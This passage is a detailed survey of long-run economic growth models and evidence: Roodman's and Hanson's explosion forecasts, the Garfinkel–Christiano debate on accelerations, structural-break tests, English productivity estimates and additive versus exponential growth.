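The standard errors are 0.05 for the preferred estimate of B and eight years for the explosion date. Roodman mildly prefers this version because it begins after the development of language, which may have changed how growth worked, and because it gives less weight to short booms and slumps in yearly figures. Under the model, given output in 2019, the probability that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10^69. That number assumes the model is correct, so it is not a guide to how confident anyone should be.

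Shocks matter much more for a small economy. In the version of the model that starts in 1 million BCE, early humans had a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman suggests our takeoff despite those odds may be a selection effect, since only a species that took off could study the question. He also suggests the model may be missing something important, such as the way population kept income near subsistence.

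For an economy as large as today's, the simple rule without shocks is a good approximation. With Roodman's estimates for the million-year series, it gives an explosion in 2058, two years before his median. We can therefore use it to calculate the growth rate a forecast implies. With B = 0.55, an explosion in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 and 8.6% in 2026, enough to double world output in eight years. Actual growth averaged 3.7% between 2000 and 2019, and has recently been nearer 3%. So the economy was already growing much more slowly than the curve implied when Roodman published it. His model could miss the latest growth rate by so much because the last few decades are a small part of the 12,000 years of data it was fitted to.

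The versions that end in 2000 show the same problem. An analyst using Roodman's method and preferred data in that year would have estimated a median explosion date of 2031. Nineteen more years of data moved the median to 2047, 16 years later. With De Long's figures, the analyst's estimate would have been 2022, which has already passed.

Roodman found this weakness himself. For each date, he calculated where actual output fell within the range that the model predicted from the previous observation. Output was unusually high relative to those predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913. From 1960 onwards, it was lower in the predicted range at every observation. The pattern was stronger when he fitted the model only to data from before each date, so it isn't a product of hindsight. A single curve therefore underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates it over the last sixty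 years.

The model also describes total output much better than productivity. Roodman applied it to income per person in France, his stand-in for the technological frontier. In the best fit, the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. He had warned that the model suits income per person less well, and the sudden rise of incomes in recent centuries is hard to fit with a smooth curve. For most of history, output grew mainly because population grew, so the model's success reflects population growth more than productivity. When Roodman fits the model to population alone, the median explosion comes in 2175, and even that requires the decline in births to reverse.

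### What an infinite prediction could mean

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He reads the singularity as a sign that the formula leaves out something that will eventually matter, and he names three candidates. First, investment takes time, while the formula lets new output produce more output instantly. Second, people may change the shares of output they consume and invest as circumstances change, but the formula holds these shares roughly fixed. Third, the Earth receives only a limited flow of usable energy.

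The first would make output enormous rather than infinite. The third could lead to collapse. Roodman simulated an economy that uses up natural resources as it grows. It accelerates much as before until resources run out and output crashes to zero. He offers this to show that accelerating growth doesn't have to end in infinity, and hopes it is unrealistic as a forecast.

A different formula can also keep the acceleration without the singularity. In a model the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so growth can speed up forever while both stay finite at every date. Over the range of available data, such a curve may look much like Kremer's. The evidence that growth has risen with size is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular explosion date.

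Roodman concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He thinks output might collapse or might rise far above its present trend, with artificial intelligence the most plausible cause of such a rise. This claim is weaker than a date of 2047 and fits the evidence better, but it is much harder to test, because a boom, a collapse or a long wait before either would all be consistent with it.

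### Why steady growth needs explaining

In Roodman's theory, economic growth normally accelerates, whereas most economic forecasts treat steady growth as normal and acceleration as something that needs a special cause. Suppose that an economy uses workers and machines, that doubling both doubles output, and that some output is used to add more of both. If the workers and machines produce enough each year to increase their own numbers by 3% at today's level of technology, they would produce enough for a 6% increase if technology became twice as good. The growth rate therefore depends on the level of technology. As long as some output also goes into research, technology keeps improving and growth keeps speeding up.

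Steady growth requires something that breaks this loop. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, breaks it by assuming that population and technology grow at constant rates that output does not affect. The economy's growth then settles down to match those rates. The model was meant to explain decades of stable growth in rich countries, but Roodman objects that it assumes that stability.

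In Roodman's theory, growth can keep accelerating even if new ideas are getting much harder to find, provided that every other input keeps expanding with output. He measures this difficulty with a number that is zero if past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones, and negative if they make new ones harder. In his main example, growth can settle down only if the number is −9 or lower. He calculates about −3 from American data for 1930–2015, which is above that threshold.

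In rich countries, higher output no longer leads to more births, so population, one of the main inputs to growth, has dropped out of the feedback loop. This makes the lack of acceleration since the mid-twentieth century much less puzzling than it would be under Roodman's theory alone, but it does not explain why growth has been so steady. If technology depends on the number of researchers, and each discovery is harder than the last, research effort has to rise at just the right pace to keep growth constant. Jones proposed that steady economic growth comes from steady population growth, but Roodman points out that American population growth fell by three-quarters over two centuries without a matching fall in the growth of income per person.

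### Did the trend end around 1960?

The essayist Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the fall in births ended the long acceleration. He charts how long the world economy took to double at different dates. For thousands of years the doubling time shortened, on a trend that pointed to a singularity in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 it stopped shortening. In Alexander's explanation, technology depends on people, and population growth stopped accelerating at about that time. In a note on the essay, repeated in the SSC Podcast (2019) version, he calls it "very speculative" and credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

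Part of the visual effect comes from how he drew the chart. Its horizontal axis shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads the last few decades over as much space as whole millennia. Measuring from 2100 instead squeezes the recent points together, and a straight line then passes close to them. Plotting doubling times against the size of the economy avoids choosing a year, and the break still appears. Roodman's results, which come from a different method, also turn down from 1960.

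Alexander's explanation for the end of the acceleration is weaker than his dating of it. Under Kremer's mechanism, the pace of invention depends on the size of the population, not its growth rate. World population has more than tripled since 1950, so technology should now be improving more than three times as fast. It isn't, so Alexander's explanation also requires discoveries to have become harder, which he accepts. Part of the rapid rise in world output after the war was also catch-up growth, rather than growth at the frontier. In the United States, income per person was already growing at about 2% a year in the late nineteenth century, so frontier growth had stopped accelerating long before births fell worldwide.

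Roodman thinks it is too early to rule out that steady growth is a temporary, century-long departure from the curve. Kremer's figures show a precedent, in which population growth fell by almost two-thirds between the last millennium BCE and the first millennium CE, then recovered. The present departure has lasted only sixty-odd years, but it is much larger than the earlier one when measured in doublings of output, which is the right measure because the formula ties growth to size. World output did not double even once in the first millennium, and it has doubled about three times since 1960. With B = 0.55, three doublings should have tripled the growth rate, which has not risen at all.

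Alexander suggests that AI might restart the acceleration by letting economies turn money directly into research, so that higher output would again produce more ideas even if population stopped growing. We can't test this against the long record, because humans did all the inventing it covers.

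## A few separate accelerations

A single curve through all of history predicts too little growth around the Industrial Revolution and too much since 1960. Both errors would be easy to explain if growth rates stayed roughly constant for long periods and rose only in a few big steps. Hanson built a model on this idea, in which world product passes through a series of growth modes, each with a fixed growth rate.

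### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson took De Long's output series from 10,000 BCE onwards and added only two earlier estimates, for 2 million and 750,000 BCE. He first modelled world product as a sum of exponentials, as if several economies grew side by side without affecting each other. The slowest-growing economy starts out largest. When a faster-growing one overtakes it, total growth shifts to the faster rate.

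He needed four terms for a good fit, and one of them matched no obvious era. It had a doubling time of 58 years, and it seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum allows. Hanson therefore tried a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode and y is the output of the new one. If a is 1, the total is x + y. A larger value of a makes the switch more abrupt, and a value close to zero makes it very gradual. The growth rate of the total is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. With this formula he needed only three modes.

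| Model | Mode | Doubling time | Largest from | Growth due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.7 doublings |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 7.5 doublings |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 doublings |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | over 6.3 doublings |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 doublings |
| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 doublings |
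| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 doublings |

In the CES version, a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which makes that change sharp. Hanson thinks this is reasonable because the two ways of life competed for the same land and labour. For the change to industry, a is only 0.094, which makes it more gradual. Farming and industry helped each other grow, because better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

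The date of 2020 for industry is strange because it means most of the twentieth-century economy still belonged to the old mode. Hanson tentatively suggests that the new mode is really the exchange of knowledge among specialists. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double.

This version implied that world growth in 2020, when the two modes were supposed to be equal, would be halfway between 0.08% and 11%, or about 5.5% a year. Actual growth was well below 4%, so Hanson's preferred model missed the recent slowdown, just as Roodman's did. The sum does somewhat better, with long-run growth of 4.6%. It also did better when Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900. The sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the next century and the CES version predicted 22-fold, compared with actual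 growth of 37-fold.

### What two transitions can support

Hanson then asked what a further mode might look like. In the CES version, farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by these factors gives 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. He got a third estimate, 2.1 weeks, by comparing hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. He called the result a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". In the abstract of his final version, he is more cautious, writing only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days within a century.

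Small changes to the method remove the precision. Nobody has observed a world economy that doubles every 6.3 years. With the actual doubling time of about 20 years, industrial growth is only 45 times as fast as farming growth, and the next doubling time is between one and five months. Hanson's own sum of exponentials gives anything from 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an early announcement of the work, gave a range of one month to four years.

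The hunting mode is especially uncertain because it depends on the two oldest estimates. One is Weiss's figure of half a million people, whose arithmetic Roodman questioned. If the true number was nearer 10 million, population would have doubled about every 125,000 years until 750,000 BCE and then fallen by more than half before farming began, leaving no steady hunting mode to compare with farming.

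Dates are even less certain. If the industrial mode produced as many doublings of output as either of the two modes before it, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson also counted how many times each mode's own output doubled while that mode was the largest, which gave 2067 or 2075.

Even with perfect data, two transitions would be a weak basis for predicting the size of a third. If a third happens and its speed-up comes from the same distribution as the first two, the chance that it falls between them is only one in three, because each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. Hanson's evidence does support the looser conclusion that another speed-up of similar size would mean doubling times of months or less, but it can't show that one will happen.

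Roodman also objects that the model has little theory behind it. Taken literally, it implies that every economic revolution was already under way two million years ago, but on too small a scale to notice. In the sum of exponentials, the industrial economy halves every 15 years going backwards from 1903, so before about 1420 it would have been smaller than one person's subsistence income. Hanson answers that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Day and Walter's *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* presents one such formal model, in which societies switch between phases or collapse, and calculates the probabilities of different histories.

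Growth in separate steps could still end in a singularity. If every mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and each is a hundred times faster than the last, infinitely many modes fit into a finite time. Roodman points out that after a mode with a doubling time of weeks, the next could arrive within days. Hanson expected physical limits to stop the process within a few decades.

### Was growth speeding up before industry?

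If growth changed pace only once or twice, it should show no steady acceleration in between. Garfinkel tested this in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* by fitting the formula from the previous section, growth rate = s × y^B, to population figures starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later dates one at a time. B was not significantly above zero until about 1750, although it was significantly below 1. For the data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

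He left out the later data because any large, lasting rise in growth makes B look positive. If an economy stood still until 1700 and then grew by 2% a year forever, a regression on its whole history would give a B above zero, even though growth changed only once. Kremer's estimate of about 1 for the full series therefore doesn't show whether growth rose in a single step or accelerated over a long period.

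Garfinkel's result depends on how he weights the data. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was significantly above zero for most of the period. That was mostly due to a single interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. When he dropped it, the effect disappeared again until around the Industrial Revolution.

In a comment on the essay, Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing the wrong claim, B = 1, when any B above zero leads to a singularity. Roodman's own estimate of B is only 0.55. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. His interval counts against Kremer's version, but it includes both zero and 0.5, so it can't distinguish steady exponential growth from a fairly strong acceleration.

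The AI researcher Paul Christiano preferred to compare average growth over very long periods. He noted that if output grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if output only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise, which is plausible.

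The answer again depends on the population estimate for 1 CE. Starting from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones's estimate of 170 million implies average growth of 0.037% a year up to 1 CE and 0.061% over the next 1,500 years. With Biraben's figures, growth averaged about 0.04% a year in both periods. Christiano accepted that errors this large could make the comparison worthless. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for a smooth acceleration without providing any against it.

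### Farming in different regions

Because the world totals are poor, Garfinkel also looked at population curves that archaeologists built from radiocarbon dates. Most show a large spike in growth within a few thousand years, often followed by a level or falling population. The archaeologists often attribute the spike to the start of intensive farming in that region. Average growth during these periods was about as fast as the usual estimates of world population growth between 1 and 1500 CE.

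If these curves are right, the agricultural revolution was a series of separate regional accelerations. A world total would blend them into one gentle rise, because they happened at different times.

Christiano was not convinced, because he had simulated growth that accelerates continuously but with random shocks, and single runs looked much like the archaeological curves. He also distrusted radiocarbon counts for periods when people were changing how they lived and what they made, since a settled village may leave more remains per person than a camp. Garfinkel had read the curves from published graphs without analysing the underlying dates. He thought there was about a one in three chance that the curves were useless for settling the question, and he admitted that archaeologists might be defining "intensive" farming as whatever came just before a population boom.

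### Irregular growth under a ceiling

Garfinkel considers Hanson's modes the neatest alternative to a smooth curve, but not the most likely one. He suspects that preindustrial growth was an irregular series of booms and collapses, with a rough upper limit on its speed. According to the atlas, China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200 CE, or 0.35% growth a year, nearly four times the world rate for 1000–1500. Such booms ended, and nothing like modern growth followed them.

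The limit he has in mind came mainly from land and energy. Nearly all the energy people used came from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store or transport their power. Doubling the workers and tools on the same land also gave much less than double the harvest. In Garfinkel's account, Chinese growth over many centuries came largely from new crops, reclaimed land and better markets, and only a little from machines. Fossil fuels and organised research later removed these limits.

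He adds that the Industrial Revolution was very local. Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions, while China had about 30 times as many people and made little technical progress at the time. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which more people produce more ideas. Christiano replied that a smooth model with realistic shocks can easily be wrong by 500 years, so it doesn't matter much which region went first, and China might have followed within a few centuries. Garfinkel doubts this, citing estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 while income per person fell by a quarter.

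It is also unclear why so many barriers fell at about the same time. Garfinkel's list of barriers includes energy, transport, education, finance and attitudes to progress. Christiano argued that a long list makes a sudden change less likely, because separate causes would normally arrive at different times and produce a gradual rise. Garfinkel's best answer is a chain reaction, such as the one the historian Robert Allen proposed. In Allen's account, trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, and the machines made further research worthwhile.

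### Extra parameters and the surprise of 1820

Hanson's CES model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple accelerating curve he tried. The comparison favors his model because it has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple accelerating curve has at most three. Christiano argued that a model should be penalized for this flexibility. If each number has ten plausible values, there are a thousand versions of the three-number curve and 100 million of the eight-number model. If the two models are equally believable at the start, each version of the larger one begins with a hundred-thousandth of the probability of each version of the smaller one. To make up for this, its best version has to make the data 100,000 times more probable than the best version of the curve does.

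Christiano also thought that three exponentials fitted the period after 1500 terribly. DeLong's figures in *The Reality of Economic Growth* show why. Population growth plus growth in output per person comes to about 0.35% a year in 1500–1800, 1.6% in the nineteenth century and more than 2.5% in 1900–1950. If this was a step, it took at least 150 years. Garfinkel replied that a change spreading from one country to another wouldn't look like a clean step in the world total, and that crops from the Americas had boosted populations elsewhere before industry did.

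Roodman's model provides some evidence on the other side. When he fitted it to data from 10,000 BCE to 1700 CE, it implied only about a 10% chance that world output would be as high as it was in 1820. This is weak evidence by itself, but it fits a wider pattern in the model's errors, with a run of observations above its predictions followed by a run below them. Independent shocks should not produce such long runs. Roodman concluded that growth may be episodic, and he put significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

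### How a small sector can change the total

Christiano suggested that some apparent steps might come from a small group that grows much faster than everyone else. The group hardly affects the world total until it is large, and then growth in the total seems to speed up suddenly. He thought farming might have worked this way, with the food people produced overtaking the food they found.

Suppose an old sector grows by 0.1% a year and a new one by 2%, and neither rate changes. The new sector starts at 0.1% of the economy. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share.

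| Year | New sector's share | Total growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 680 years |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.11% | 615 years |
| 200 | 4% | 0.18% | 382 years |
| 300 | 23% | 0.54% | 129 years |
| 400 | 67% | 1.37% | 51 years |
| 500 | 93% | 1.87% | 37 years |
| 600 | 99% | 1.98% | 35 years |

Almost nothing seems to happen for 200 years, and then growth rises more than sevenfold in the next 200. Whatever caused the rise came before year 0, though historians would probably look for an event around year 250.

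The same numbers can also look like the start of a singularity. Between years 200 and 400, the economy becomes 3.5 times as large and its growth rate 7.5 times as high, which implies a B of about 1.6. Growth is about to level off at 2%, but an analyst in year 400 who applied the rule from the previous section would predict infinite output in about 45 years. The analyst would need separate figures for the two sectors to see that growth was about to level off.

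Real sectors rarely keep growing at the same rate. Hanson notes that many processes grow faster than the economy, but almost all of them slow down as they become limited by its size. A sector can also improve rapidly without becoming a larger share of the economy. In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that farming and manufacturing have made astonishing recent advances that barely affect overall growth, because both are now small parts of rich economies.

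Christiano applied the idea to AI. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy, and about ten points one or two years after that.

### What each picture implies today

If growth follows a smooth accelerating curve, the past predicts further acceleration, so a person who claims to see it doesn't need to point to a special cause. They must still explain why growth has not risen since 1960.

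If growth rises in rare steps, most periods don't contain one, so anyone who claims that one is happening now needs to point to a specific cause. An unusually fast-growing new sector would be a start, but there must also be reason to think it can keep growing once it is large. In Garfinkel's account, they must identify which limit on growth has gone. A few good years would prove little, since there were many booms while the old limit was in place.

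Christiano's position is somewhere between these. He expects accelerations to arrive at random, with some chance during each doubling of output, so the recent past counts for more than its length in years suggests. Sixty years without acceleration would have been trivial evidence of stagnation in the Bronze Age, when output hardly changed in that time, but it is substantial evidence now. He therefore thinks stagnation has become more likely, but renewed acceleration is still his best single guess.

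Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* is part of a series arguing that AI could make this the most important century. According to the note, that argument would be somewhat weaker if growth had come in steps, but it would survive because constant growth would still not have been the historical norm. This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses any future acceleration as unprecedented, but it gives no reason to expect one in a particular decade.

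The pictures also differ in how much warning people would get. AI Impacts quotes Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A smooth acceleration would normally include that slower doubling. In Hanson's illustration of a new mode, the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

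## National records: accelerations that lasted and those that faded

World totals are too coarse to show exactly when growth changed pace, but a few countries have much better records. England has wage and population figures for nearly every decade since 1250, and the United States has yearly productivity figures from 1890.

The economic historian Walt Rostow expected such records to show a distinct moment when each country's modern growth began. In a 1956 article and in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), he described a "take-off" lasting two or three decades, in which investment rises from about 5% of national income to more than 10%. Suppose it takes 3.5 units of capital to produce one extra unit of output a year. Investing 5% of income then raises output by about 1.4% a year, which population growth can absorb entirely. Investing 10% raises output by almost 3%, so income per person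 starts to rise. Rostow dated the British take-off to 1783–1802, the American one to 1843–60 and the Japanese one to 1878–1900.

Simon Kuznets, who had done much to create modern national accounts, checked these dates against the available figures at a conference in 1960. Investment's share of income and the growth rate of output had usually changed over much longer periods than the short ones Rostow gave. Within Rostow's periods, the investment share had not doubled and output growth had not risen sharply.

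Revised estimates in the 1980s made British growth look even less like a take-off. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had estimated in 1962 that income per person grew by 1.08% a year in 1780–1801 and 1.61% in 1801–31. Nicholas Crafts, working along the same lines as Knick Harley, cut these rates to 0.35% and 0.52%. Cotton and iron grew very quickly, but they were a small part of the economy, and earlier estimates had given fast-growing industries too much weight.

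Slower growth after 1780 also implies that the country was already richer by then. Income per person in 1780 was about half its 1831 level in Deane and Cole's figures, but almost four-fifths in Crafts's. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson point out in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) that substantial growth must therefore have happened before 1780. Crafts's revision made the Industrial Revolution less abrupt and moved part of the growth that needs explaining back by a century or more.

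### How to test for a break

A rise in growth may be nothing more than a lucky run of years. A structural break is a date at which the parameters of a trend change, and a test for one estimates how often chance alone would produce a rise as large as the one observed. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Choose a measure and decide what "no change" means, usually a constant percentage growth rate.
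2. Split the record at some date and calculate average growth on each side.
3. Divide the difference between the averages by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance.
4. Square the result and compare it with 3.84, a value that chance exceeds only 5% of the time.

Suppose growth averages 1% a year over 40 years and 2% over the next 40, while single years vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 2 × √(1/40 + 1/40), or 0.45 points. Dividing the 1-point difference by its standard error and squaring the result gives 5.0, which passes the test.

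That verdict holds only if the date came from outside the data, for example from the year of a revolution. A researcher who tries every date and keeps the best one is much more likely to get a false alarm. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 40% risk of at least one. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so they are far from independent, and the correct bar is harder to calculate. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated it in 1993. For a single growth rate, it is nearly 9 if the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the record. The example now fails, because the two averages would have to differ by about 1.3 points instead of 1.

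Because such a search leaves out the ends of the record, it can't identify a very recent change in growth. In a hundred-year record ending in 2026, the latest date it could identify is around 2011. Even if we knew the old growth rate exactly, and yearly variation stayed the same, a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 15 years to become significant if we knew the date in advance, and about 35 if we had to search for it. A rise of two points would take about four years with a known date and nine with a search. Booms and slumps last several years, so the real waits are longer.

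### When English productivity began to grow

Wages are a poor guide to technology in medieval England, because they rose when plague made workers scarce. Bouscasse and colleagues separate the two effects with a simple equation:

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log number of workers

The number α measures how much wages fall as workers become more numerous on the same land. Bouscasse and colleagues use the Black Death to estimate it at 0.70, comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s. At that value, halving the workforce raises wages by 62% even if production methods don't improve. Once they account for population, they attribute any remaining change in wages to productivity.

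Between 1300 and 1450 the English population halved and wages rose substantially. Population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels. Productivity therefore had not grown much, because otherwise the same number of workers would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together for the first time.

The most probable date for the start of productivity growth is 1600, but that date is uncertain. In their simplest model, Bouscasse and colleagues put the probability of a break before 1640 at 60%, and before 1680 at 73%. It is therefore fairly likely, but far from certain, that growth started before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, to which some economists attribute it. They also assumed exactly two breaks, one somewhere between 1550 and 1800 and another in 1810, which they chose to represent the Industrial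 Revolution.

Growth rates depend much more heavily on the model than the starting date does. The table gives average productivity growth per decade.

| Model | Before about 1600 | From then to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 (preferred) | 0% | 2% | 5% |

In the preferred model, production can depend less on land after 1760, because steam engines ran on coal rather than energy from plants. Before the Industrial Revolution, 1% more land would have raised output by an estimated 0.54%, but by 1860 the figure was only 0.29%. This change explains much of the growth that the other two models count as productivity growth.

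The acceleration of 1810 is huge or modest depending on whether escaping the limits of land counts as higher productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues say that choice depends on how detailed a model one wants. In their preferred version, the 95% range for productivity growth is 1% to 4% a decade before 1810 and 3% to 8% after, so even the size of the modest acceleration is uncertain.

These estimates have also changed between versions. An earlier draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* gave 3% a decade for 1600–1760 and 6% for 1770–1860, with growth again starting in 1600. The estimates differ even more from the series that the economic historian Gregory Clark built from wages, rents and returns on capital, in which English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. Part of the disagreement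 comes from an error in the best-known version of Clark's series, which made productivity appear to fall by more than a fifth between the 1540s and the 1550s.

### Growth by equal amounts

All these tests assume that, without a break, growth would be a constant percentage each year. Philippon's additive model instead assumes growth by a constant amount. Since 1947, American productivity has risen by about 2.5% of its 1947 level per year. That was a growth rate of 2.5% at the start but 1.25% forty years later, when productivity had doubled.

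Over a few decades, the two models are hard to tell apart. Both fit the American figures for 1947–83 about equally well, so Philippon compared their forecasts for 1984–2019. The exponential model, in which productivity grows by a constant percentage, forecast far too much productivity, while the additive model, in which it grows by a constant amount, came close. To test whether this could be luck, Philippon simulated 5,000 histories in which growth was exponential and measured how well each model forecast them. The additive model beat the exponential one by as much as it had in the real data in only 2% of the histories, or 4% of those in which growth happened to slow down.

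The 2026 test by Jones and colleagues uses a longer record, from 1890 to 2022, and lets the trend in each model drift over time. At each date, they estimate the current trend using only earlier productivity figures and forecast productivity ten years ahead. They then score each model by the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. They start with 90% of the weight on the exponential model, and the weights hardly change until the 1970s. After that, nearly all the weight shifts to the additive model, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. The additive model's average squared forecast error is less than half that of the exponential model.

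Similar comparisons for 23 countries favour the additive model in all but one. (The exception is Ireland in the paper's text but Greece in its table of errors.) Productivity in Taiwan also grew by roughly equal amounts during its "miracle". China is ambiguous, because its productivity went from stagnation to rapid growth around 1980 and accelerated again between 2000 and 2010. Jones and colleagues don't claim that growth is exactly additive, and say a model with only slight acceleration could also fit.

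The amount added each year has changed over history, however. Philippon built a long series for the technological frontier from British data up to 1930 and American data after that. The growth rates in the table follow from his yearly gains.

| Period | Gain per year (1930 level = 100) | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.1 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
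| 1930–2020 | 4.2 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

On this reading, each acceleration is a sudden rise in the growth rate followed by a long decline. Philippon connects the breaks of 1830 and 1930 with new technologies that spread across the whole economy, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. The break around 1650 came too early to be explained by steam and factories, and he suggests that people working more may explain part of it. He had no figures for hours worked then, so he estimated productivity from income per person.

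The ninefold increase in 1930 is certainly too large, because the spliced series switches countries in that year. In the American data alone, the yearly gain rose about three and a half times, from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, on a scale where 1890 is 1. A search of the American series finds a break in 1933, with a test value of 21.7, well above the stricter threshold of about 9. So there is good evidence for a break in the 1930s under the additive model.

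### How the baseline decides what counts as an acceleration

Whether American productivity growth has sped up slightly or slowed down in recent decades depends on whether it is measured in amounts or percentages. In Philippon's figures, with 1947 set to 1, productivity rose by 0.023 a year between 1947 and 1990 and by 0.027 a year from 1991 to 2019, so the yearly gain increased by about a sixth. Over the same two periods, the growth rate fell from about 1.6% to 1.1%, which is the well-known productivity slowdown. The euro area slowed down on either measure, with its yearly gain falling by more than half.

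Jones and colleagues find the same contrast when they estimate the break dates from the data. The additive model shows one clear break, an increase in the 1930s. The exponential model shows an increase around the 1940s and a decrease around the 1960s. If the additive model is right, the slowdown in American productivity growth after the 1960s does not need explaining.

A switch to constant percentage growth would take a long time to notice. Philippon estimates that the two models' forecasts clearly differ after roughly √(2nσ)/g years, where g is the starting growth rate, σ is the measurement error and n is how many times larger than that error the gap must be. With growth of 2%, an error of 1% and a gap twice as large as the error, this takes 10 years. With growth of about 0.85%, which is what the additive model implies for American productivity today, it takes 24 years.

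The pattern of growth also depends on the measure. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) starts from the fact that American income per person has grown at a nearly constant percentage rate since about 1830. This conflicts less with Philippon's evidence than it seems to, because firms also invest in more equipment as productivity rises. Output per hour therefore grows by increasing amounts even if productivity grows by equal amounts. But Horii points out that Philippon's theory can sustain long-term growth only if new technologies occasionally arrive and each one makes the productivity gains larger.

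Horii also argues that exponential growth in income isn't evidence that invention itself is exponential. Statisticians estimate how much output grew from one year to the next, using the same prices for both years, and then multiply these yearly changes together. People gradually shift their spending to new products, so the total can grow at a steady percentage rate even if no single product grows exponentially in quantity or quality. Income per person can therefore grow at a steady rate while new products arrive at a constant pace.

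Neither model that Jones and colleagues compared predicted the break of the 1930s. The additive model has been the better guide to productivity between breaks, but its success is very little help in predicting when the next break will come.

### Golden ages that ended

Several societies grew for long periods before the Industrial Revolution. The sociologist Jack Goldstone called these periods "efflorescences" in 2002. Bouscasse and colleagues list ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and the golden age of Holland as examples. Song China had printed books, paper money and a large iron industry. The Dutch Republic was the richest country in Europe in the seventeenth century, but its growth then faltered and Britain overtook it.

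Economists have often cited these periods against Malthus, but Bouscasse and colleagues show that population growth needn't wipe out a gain in income quickly. In their model, wages settle where the upward push from productivity growth balances the downward push from population growth:

wage compared with no growth = e^(μ/(αγ))

Here μ is productivity growth per decade, α is the importance of land, and γ is how strongly population growth responds to income. For preindustrial England, in the version that allows for changes in days worked, α is 0.49 and γ is 0.09. Productivity growth of 3% a decade therefore raises wages by a factor of e^0.68, or about two, and growth of 6% raises them by a factor of about four.

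Wages also adjust very slowly. After a shock, they take 116 years to move halfway back to their long-run level in this version, and 354 years in the version with constant working days. Growth of well under 1% a year could therefore make a society much richer over a few centuries, and its wealth would fade only gradually after productivity stopped rising. These numbers come from England, and the estimate of γ is imprecise, so we can't use them to infer what happened in China or Holland. They do show that incomes could rise for a century in an economy that was still Malthusian. During its first 150 years, the English growth that began around 1600 might have looked like one more efflorescence.

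### Accelerations since the 1950s

Modern national accounts make it possible to count accelerations, including those that failed. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched the records of 110 countries for starting dates between 1957 and 1992. An episode had to meet three conditions:

- Income per person grew by at least 3.5% a year over an eight-year window.
- This rate was at least 2 percentage points higher than in the window before.
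- Income at the end exceeded its earlier peak, which rules out mere recoveries.

When several neighbouring years qualified, they chose the starting date at which a change in trend fitted the data best.

They found 83 episodes in 60 countries, with 23 countries having two each. On average, a country had a 2.7% chance of starting one in any given year, or about one in four over a decade. The median increase in annual growth was 4 percentage points. Famous examples include South Korea's from 1962 and China's from 1978. Even the United States qualifies in 1961, when growth rose from 0.9% to 3.9% a year, although its income per person has stayed close to a 2% growth trend since the nineteenth century.

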